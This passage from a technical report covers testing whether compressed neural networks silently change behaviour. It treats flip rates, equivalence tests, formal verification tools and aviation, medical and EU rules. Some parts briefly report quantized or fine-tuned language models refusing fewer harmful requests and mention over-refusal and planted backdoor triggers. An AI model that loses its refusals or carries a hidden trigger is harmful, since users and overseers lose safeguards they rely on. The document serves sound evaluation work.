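A test of direction can give a high P-value even when many answers change. In Kaya's study of refusal, 104 labels of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B flipped, 52 in each direction, which gives P = 1. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical language models, points out that a flip count ignores direction, while a test of direction can miss opposite effects that cancel. A developer therefore needs both the count and the test.

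The flip rate also needs a baseline, because some labels may flip even under a mild change. Kaya's 8-bit copy of the same model flipped 10.1% of labels and the 4-bit copy flipped 18.5%, so more than half of the 4-bit figure may be flips of this kind. When a model chooses tokens at random, its answers can also differ between runs without any modification. If it answers "yes" to an item with probability p and "no" otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9.

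Finally, a non-significant result does not prove that two versions are equivalent, because the test may have been too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends an equivalence test instead. The developer first declares an equivalence margin, the largest net shift they would accept. (It is unrelated to the margin between two answers' scores.) The copy passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the net shift lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

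In the example, the interval runs from −3.6 to −0.4 points, so the copy would pass with a margin of 4 points but not 3. The data therefore show neither a difference at the 0.05 level nor equivalence within 3 points.

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh also collected 1,707 before-and-after comparisons from public test results. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those, some answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

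### How many items a test needs

Let f be the flip rate and d the net shift that the developer wants to detect. For a two-sided McNemar's test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of that size, the number of items is approximately

n = (1.96 √f + 0.84 √(f − d²))² / d².

If 10% of items flip, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 310 items and detecting a 2-point shift takes about 1,960. The 1,000-item test in the example would detect a true 2-point shift only about half the time.

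To show equivalence within a margin m with the same power, when the true shift is zero, the developer needs about

n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × f / m².

| Flip rate | Items to detect a 5-point shift | Items to detect a 2-point shift | Items to show equivalence within 2 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 155 | 980 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 310 | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| 20% | 625 | 3,920 | 4,280 |

Singh gives lower figures for equivalence. For MMLU, where the typical flip rate was 14%, Singh calculates 2,164 items for a margin of 2 points. That formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, but 0.84 is right only if the copy has to pass a single test. Equivalence takes two tests, one showing that the net shift is above −2 points and one showing that it is below +2. With 2,164 items, the chance of passing both is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 3,000 items. If the true shift is not zero, even more items are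 needed.

These numbers apply only if both versions answer the same items. Singh estimates that testing them on separate samples would take about four times as many items on average.

The developer needs correct labels only for the items on which the two versions give different answers. If both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the net shift. If the versions differ on 12% of 1,960 items, the developer needs about 235 labels.

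### A test sequence for a release

The experiments on modified networks suggest the following sequence. Each step rests on separate evidence, not on a trial of the whole sequence.

1. Fix the exact build, chat template, decoding settings and software that users will receive, and run every test on that combination. Corrections to a chat template raised the number of valid tool calls in vLLM from 218 to about 1,000 with the same weights. Repeating a quantization with different sample text also produces a new build. When Singh did this, the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ reversed in 5 of 8 comparisons.
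2. Declare the acceptable margins, then measure the background flip rate with an 8-bit copy or a second run of the original.
3. Compare flips and net shift on the tasks users will actually give the model, including long answers. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B kept its MMLU score but fell from 30.2% to 22.0% on written mathematics.
4. Break the results down by group and rare class. In one skin-lesion network, 4-bit rounding raised average accuracy by 0.1 points while accuracy for the worst-served group fell by 1.9. If there are many classes, some will seem to change by chance, so check these again on new items. Look at the flipped items too, since many pruning-identified exemplars turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled.
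5. Test shifted inputs, such as fog, noise, another hospital's scans or other languages. A ResNet18 could lose 86% of its weights before its error rate rose noticeably on clean images, but only 64% on corrupted ones.
6. Test safety directly. Nine of Kadadekar's 45 compressed builds kept their quality but refused at least 10 points fewer harmful requests, and the refusal-template index is no shortcut because it requires the same replies. Include harmless requests to detect excessive refusal. Read a sample of the replies as well, because a curly apostrophe once made a model appear to comply with 70% of harmful requests.
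7. Run a search such as DFLARE from seeds for which an error would be especially costly, and see what kinds of change cause flips.
8. Repeat the tests after every change to the weights, adapters, software or hardware. At Anthropic, removing an old workaround exposed a fault that lowered the quality of answers for users.

Singh proposes that developers who publish a claim of equivalence should state the margin, run the equivalence test, report flips alongside the net shift, say how many items the test needed, and release the answers item by item. Outsiders can then check the claim.

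### Limits of these tests

All of these comparisons require the original network. Customers of a closed model can't run the original, and a company that downloads only a quantized file may have no record of how the full-precision version behaved. An image network adapted to new labels is also hard to compare with its original, because the two networks have different sets of possible outputs.

Automated scoring can add larger errors than compression does. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored 2,250 tutoring dialogues with both a strict text match and a language model acting as judge. The two methods disagreed on 1,016 dialogues, of which the judge passed 949 that the strict match had failed. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, one uncompressed model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Scoring the original and modified networks the same way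 doesn't always cancel such errors, as the apostrophe case shows.

The amount of data needed limits how finely a developer can divide the results. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a developer must sample about 31,000 items at random to find 310 of its members. Developers can save effort by starting with the items that have the smallest margins between the top two probabilities. Hu and colleagues found that the margin distinguished flips from other items better than three other measures of uncertainty in 27 of 30 comparisons. But 238 of their flips had margins of more than 95 percentage points, so a review of uncertain items alone would have missed them. All 238 came from 8-bit copies made with Google's tool.

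A test that finds no flips can also miss rare failures. If none of 3,000 random items flip, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true flip rate is below about 0.1%. For a service with a million requests a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 flips daily. This limit applies only to the kinds of input and behaviour in the test, so it would not cover a language left out of the test or a hidden trigger planted in the model. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude such deliberate backdoors from CompD's scope.

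## Proofs of equivalence and certification rules

A formal proof can cover every input in a region, even when there are too many to test individually. In equivalence verification, software treats the original network and its modified copy as two formulas, and either proves that they agree throughout the region or looks for an input on which they differ.

### What a proof can establish

Let f be the original network and f′ the copy. "Agree" can mean several things:

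- **Bounded difference:** for every input x in the region, each score in f′(x) is within ε of the same score in f(x).
- **Same class:** for every x in the region, both networks give the highest score to the same class.
- **Probable similarity:** the bounded difference holds for at least a share γ of the region, such as 99.99%.

If every score of the modified network is within ε of the original's, the predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same only where the original's margin, the gap between its top two scores, is larger than 2ε. This is because the top score can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. With ε = 0.1, a decision with a margin of 0.3 is safe, but one with a margin of 0.15 might flip.

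The region of inputs a proof covers matters as much as the property it establishes. This region often consists of all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, in which case the proof doesn't cover other photographs. A proof also applies to only one build of the network. *When Can Depth Replace Precision* (2026) describes equivalence verification as a question about two fixed networks, so quantizing again with different settings requires a new proof.

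### Passing a difference through a layer

Verifiers compute with intervals instead of single inputs. The neuron from the earlier quantization example has the weights −0.80, 0.37, 0.12 and −0.04, which quantization changes to −0.80, 0.40, 0.10 and 0. If each of its four inputs can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the original weighted sum lies between −0.84 and 0.49, and the quantized sum between −0.80 and 0.50.

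| Method | Lowest possible change in the sum | Highest possible change in the sum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bound each sum separately, then subtract | −1.29 | +1.34 |
| Bound the difference directly | −0.02 | +0.07 |

The first method is nearly useless because it allows the two networks to receive different inputs. The second gives both the same input, so the change is 0.03x₂ − 0.02x₃ + 0.04x₄.

Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the change still lies between −0.02 and 0.07. For a weight w in the next layer, with quantized value w′, the rule is

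new difference = w′ × (old difference) + (w′ − w) × a,

where a is the original neuron's output, here between 0 and 0.49. If w = 0.52 and w′ = 0.50, the first term lies between −0.010 and 0.035 and the second between −0.010 and 0. The new difference therefore lies between −0.020 and 0.035. If these bounds held for every class's score, no margin could shrink by more than 0.055, and every decision in the region with a larger margin would stand.

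The inputs 1, 1, 1 and 5 from the earlier example lie outside this region. For them, the first sum changes by 0.21, three times the proved limit.

The bounds also become looser with every layer. The lower limit of −0.020 assumes an old difference of −0.02 and an output of 0.49 at the same time, but the output reaches 0.49 only for inputs where the difference is +0.01. Some tools, including *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), reduce this problem by passing linear formulas in the inputs from layer to layer instead of plain numbers. For pruned networks, SimCert puts a zero where each removed neuron was, so that the neurons in the two networks still correspond.

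### CEG4N: choosing the bits with a verifier

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, built the proof into quantization. Their program alternates between two steps:

1. A search algorithm chooses the number of bits for each layer. It looks for the smallest total at which the copy and the original agree on a stored list of inputs.
2. A verifier looks in the chosen regions for an input that the copy puts in a different class. If it finds such a counterexample, the program adds it to the list and returns to step 1. If the verifier proves that there is none, the program keeps the copy.

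The program took minutes on tiny networks that classify flowers or wheat seeds, and on five 300-neuron networks from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. It took hours on two networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 20 and 35 neurons. It succeeded on these only when at most 10 of the 784 pixels could vary, and timed out when all of them could.

In every completed run, the first candidate passed, so the experiments never tested whether counterexamples help the search.

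The copies that passed could still be much less accurate than their originals. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% for one flower network and from 92.0% to 86.7% for the smaller digit network. This was possible because Matos and colleagues proved agreement only in regions around one sample per class, and the copies' new errors lay outside those regions.

### CoMPAQt: correcting answers at run time

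Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, accept that a quantized copy will classify some inputs differently from its original. For each class, their program, CoMPAQt, computes in advance the largest margin with which the copy can choose that class while the original chooses another. This threshold holds for every possible input, so if the copy's margin on a new input is above it, the original must choose the same class.

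The device checks the margin each time it runs the network. If the margin is too small, the device switches to a more precise copy and, as a last resort, to the original. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit copy chooses this class with a margin of 2. The device then skips the 12-bit copy, whose margin would probably also be too small, and runs the 16-bit one.

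Computing the thresholds is hard because the 8-bit version of a ReLU has 256 steps, whereas an ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces. CoMPAQt encloses the steps in a simple shape and passes the problem to an optimiser. The enclosure can make a threshold larger than necessary but never too small. Each class needs its own threshold at each precision, and computing one took about 0.4 to 1.5 hours on 32 processor cores, with a time limit of 1.5 hours.

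The table shows two networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. One predicts income from census data and the other recognises digits.

| Network | Bits | Test inputs on which copy and original agreed | Test inputs with proved agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 8 | 98.69% | 64.05% |
| Income | 12 | 99.94% | 96.27% |
| Income | 16 | 99.99% | 99.67% |
| Digits | 8 | 98.66% | 13.95% |
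| Digits | 12 | 99.91% | 90.98% |
| Digits | 16 | 99.99% | 99.42% |

The 8-bit digit network agreed with its original on nearly all test images, but CoMPAQt could guarantee agreement for only one in seven, so the device has to check the rest with more precise copies. Averaged over the networks tested, the corrected system needed about a quarter of the original's multiplication work, but twice as much as a plain 8-bit copy. The device also has to store the original, so the system saves computation but not memory.

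A second version avoids this by using several separately trained low-precision networks. The device tries them in turn until one exceeds its threshold, and warns the user if none does. When the second or third network gives the answer, the proof guarantees only that this network agrees with its own full-precision version, which may disagree with the original network.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters using small collision-avoidance networks. The corrected system always followed the same path as the original networks. Plain 4-bit copies sometimes took a different path, and in one encounter brought the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other.

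The reported average path differences, 72,104 feet at 8 bits and 1,295,527 feet at 4 bits, are hard to take literally. Two paths could end 1,295,527 feet apart in a 300-second simulation only if they ran in opposite directions, each at about twice the speed of sound. The figures may be sums of the differences at each time step.

### SimCert: guarantees for most inputs

A proof of full equivalence can fail because of a single unusual input, even one users would never send. Li and colleagues therefore require only that the difference between the two networks' outputs stay within ε for a share γ of the input region. SimCert first computes linear upper and lower limits on the difference, then bounds how often these limits can exceed ε.

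In SimCert's example, an input x is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the difference between the two networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. An older method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values, guarantees that the size of this difference stays within 0.5 with a probability of at least 13.9%. SimCert raises the guarantee to 23.6% by using Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account.

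Both figures are far too conservative. The upper limit never exceeds 0.43, and the lower limit drops below −0.5 only when x is below −0.56, so the difference stays within 0.5 at least 78% of the time. This direct calculation is easy with one input but much harder with thousands, so general inequalities are useful.

In the largest test, Li and colleagues pruned 1% to 15% of a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. They let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. At 10% pruning and ε = 0.1, a proof for all inputs covered changes of up to 0.299 per pixel, while SimCert's 99.99% guarantee covered changes of up to 0.350.

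The 99.99% applies to random changes to those pixels, not to the photographs a camera takes. The guarantee limits only how much the scores can change, so a decision with a small margin can still flip. The pruning was also light compared with the 50% to 90% common in the experiments on image classifiers.

### How far these proofs are from language models

The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes:

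| Tool | Largest fully connected network tested | Weights, approximate | Inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| CEG4N | 35 neurons, digits | 20,000 | 10 pixels varying around chosen images | hours |
| CoMPAQt | 100 neurons, digits | 42,000 | all possible images | 0.4 to 1.5 hours per threshold |
| SimCert | 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | 20 million | 30 pixels varying around chosen images | not reported |

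An 8-billion-weight language model is about 400 times as large as SimCert's network and 190,000 times as large as CoMPAQt's. The computation needed for an exact proof can also grow much faster than the number of weights, because the proof may have to consider each ReLU both on and off, which doubles the number of cases with every neuron. Language models also multiply activations by one another, so the simple rule for a layer is not enough. Li and colleagues leave Transformers, the design behind most language models, to future work.

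The main obstacle to proving equivalence is that compressed networks are usually not equivalent to their originals, and faster software would not change that. Four-bit language models often choose a different next token from their originals. For 21 compressed image classifiers, search-based testing found inputs near every starting image that the compressed and original versions labeled differently. A realistic proof would have to cover a narrower region of inputs, tolerate some disagreement, or come with a fallback such as CoMPAQt's.

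Developers can also prove a property of the copy itself, for instance that no small change to an image's pixels leads to a wrong class. If this holds for both versions on the same image, they give the same class for every such change. Normally the verifier has to start from scratch after every quantization, pruning or fine-tuning. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save time by reusing the way the original's proof split the problem into cases. This made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu.

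*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) trains the full network and compressed versions of it together in advance, so that they all remain provably robust. For quantization, the training searches for the most damaging weight changes within a set limit, as a stand-in for rounding errors. As with accuracy, though, the share of images that pass such a proof can stay the same even when the set of images that pass changes.

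### Aviation guidance

Proofs usually treat a network as a mathematical formula, but an aircraft runs a particular file on particular hardware. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore has separate steps for checking the network in the environment where it was trained (learning process verification), implementing the trained model, and checking it in the form the aircraft will run (inference model verification).

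*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an expressly non-binding report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, explains the reasons for this separation. According to the report, quantization after training can invalidate properties established for the original network, and repeated pruning and retraining makes changes hard to trace.

The report describes three conditions that a developer might impose on the copy. The strictest is that its output equals the original's for every input. A weaker one is that the outputs always stay within ε of each other. The weakest requires closeness only on average or with high probability, for example

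P(f′(x) = f(x)) > 1 − ε′,

where x is a random input from actual operation. For a classifier's decisions, this last condition is a limit on the flip rate.

Cima and colleagues consider even these conditions hard to prove in some cases. They suggest the following procedure:

1. Carry out any pruning or quantization that needs further training during the original training phase, so that learning verification already covers the result.
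2. Check how well the trained network performs on new data.
3. Assess what the remaining conversions change.
4. On the target hardware, verify again every property that the developer cannot carry over with enough confidence, and analyse any differences from the trained network.

After pruning or quantization, the developer may have to retest the network's performance on new data, robustness and explainability. The developer also has to check running time and memory use on the target hardware, which can be slow because aircraft computers are not built to process large test sets.

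The procedure assesses performance by comparing the two versions' average error on the same data, so corrected errors offset new ones. The flip-rate condition would reveal both kinds of change, but under the report's rules, the developer chooses which condition to use.

The MLEAP consortium, which did a research project for EASA, also assigns tests with noisy and corrupted data to both verification steps. Such tests could reveal the losses that pruned classifiers showed on corrupted images.

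These ideas are on their way into regulation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal sets out a general framework, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to particular areas of aviation.

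In industry, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE took on drafting ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that use machine learning.

Researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have addressed the narrower problem that converting a network for new hardware can change what it computes. They proposed extending NNEF, a format for exchanging trained networks, so that engineers can trace how an implementation divides the work among processors. This helps preserve what the network computes during conversion. It cannot undo the effects of quantization, because a faithful conversion of a quantized network also preserves the predictions that quantization flipped.

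### Medical-device and AI law

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA can authorise specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer then needs no new submission to release a change that follows the plan.

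A plan could cover quantizing a network that reads X-rays or adapting it to another hospital's scanner. The plan's acceptance criteria determine whether it would catch a silent change. If they require only an average score, the plan could miss that the network no longer recognizes a rare disease, which a minimum score for each disease could reveal.

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change, for example a hospital that retrains a system it has bought, takes over the provider's duties.

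This definition is partly circular for compression. Unplanned quantization counts as substantial if it affects compliance, but to find out whether it does, the developer may have to run the same tests that a new assessment would require. A developer who compares only average accuracy and finds no change may wrongly conclude that no new assessment is necessary.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, instead consider how much computing a modification takes. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Post-training quantization and LoRA training stay far below this limit. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to the change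 in behaviour.

### Would the rules catch silent changes?

Average accuracy would not reveal any of the changes in the table below. Some of the guidance and law goes further:

| Change seen in experiments | Provision that could reveal it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit language models changed 6% to 17% of their answers on MMLU, with accuracy down by about 2 points at most | Limit on disagreement in the EASA and Daedalean report | Optional, and written for aviation |
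| 4-bit rounding cost the worst-served group in a skin-lesion network 1.9 points while the average rose | AI Act duty to report performance for specific groups | Applies to high-risk systems, "when appropriate" |
| A ResNet18 pruned to 80% matched its original on clean images but probably not on many corrupted ones | Robustness requirements in the AI Act and aviation guidance | The developer has to test the right kinds of corruption |
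| A 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused about 23 points fewer harmful requests at nearly the same quality | AI Act duty to carry out adversarial testing | Applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which small models rarely are |

The rules therefore call for more than measuring accuracy again, but they leave much of the choice of measures and tolerances to the developer. A developer could meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement without counting flips, because the Act does not limit how many individual decisions may differ from the original network's.

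The gap is widest for openly published language models. Someone who downloads one, quantizes it to 4 bits and publishes the result will normally stay below the Commission's computing limit, and so has no duty as a model provider to test whether the quantized model still refuses harmful requests. A company that uses the quantized model in a high-risk system has to assess that system, but people who run the model on their own computers have only the tests that its publisher chose to run.
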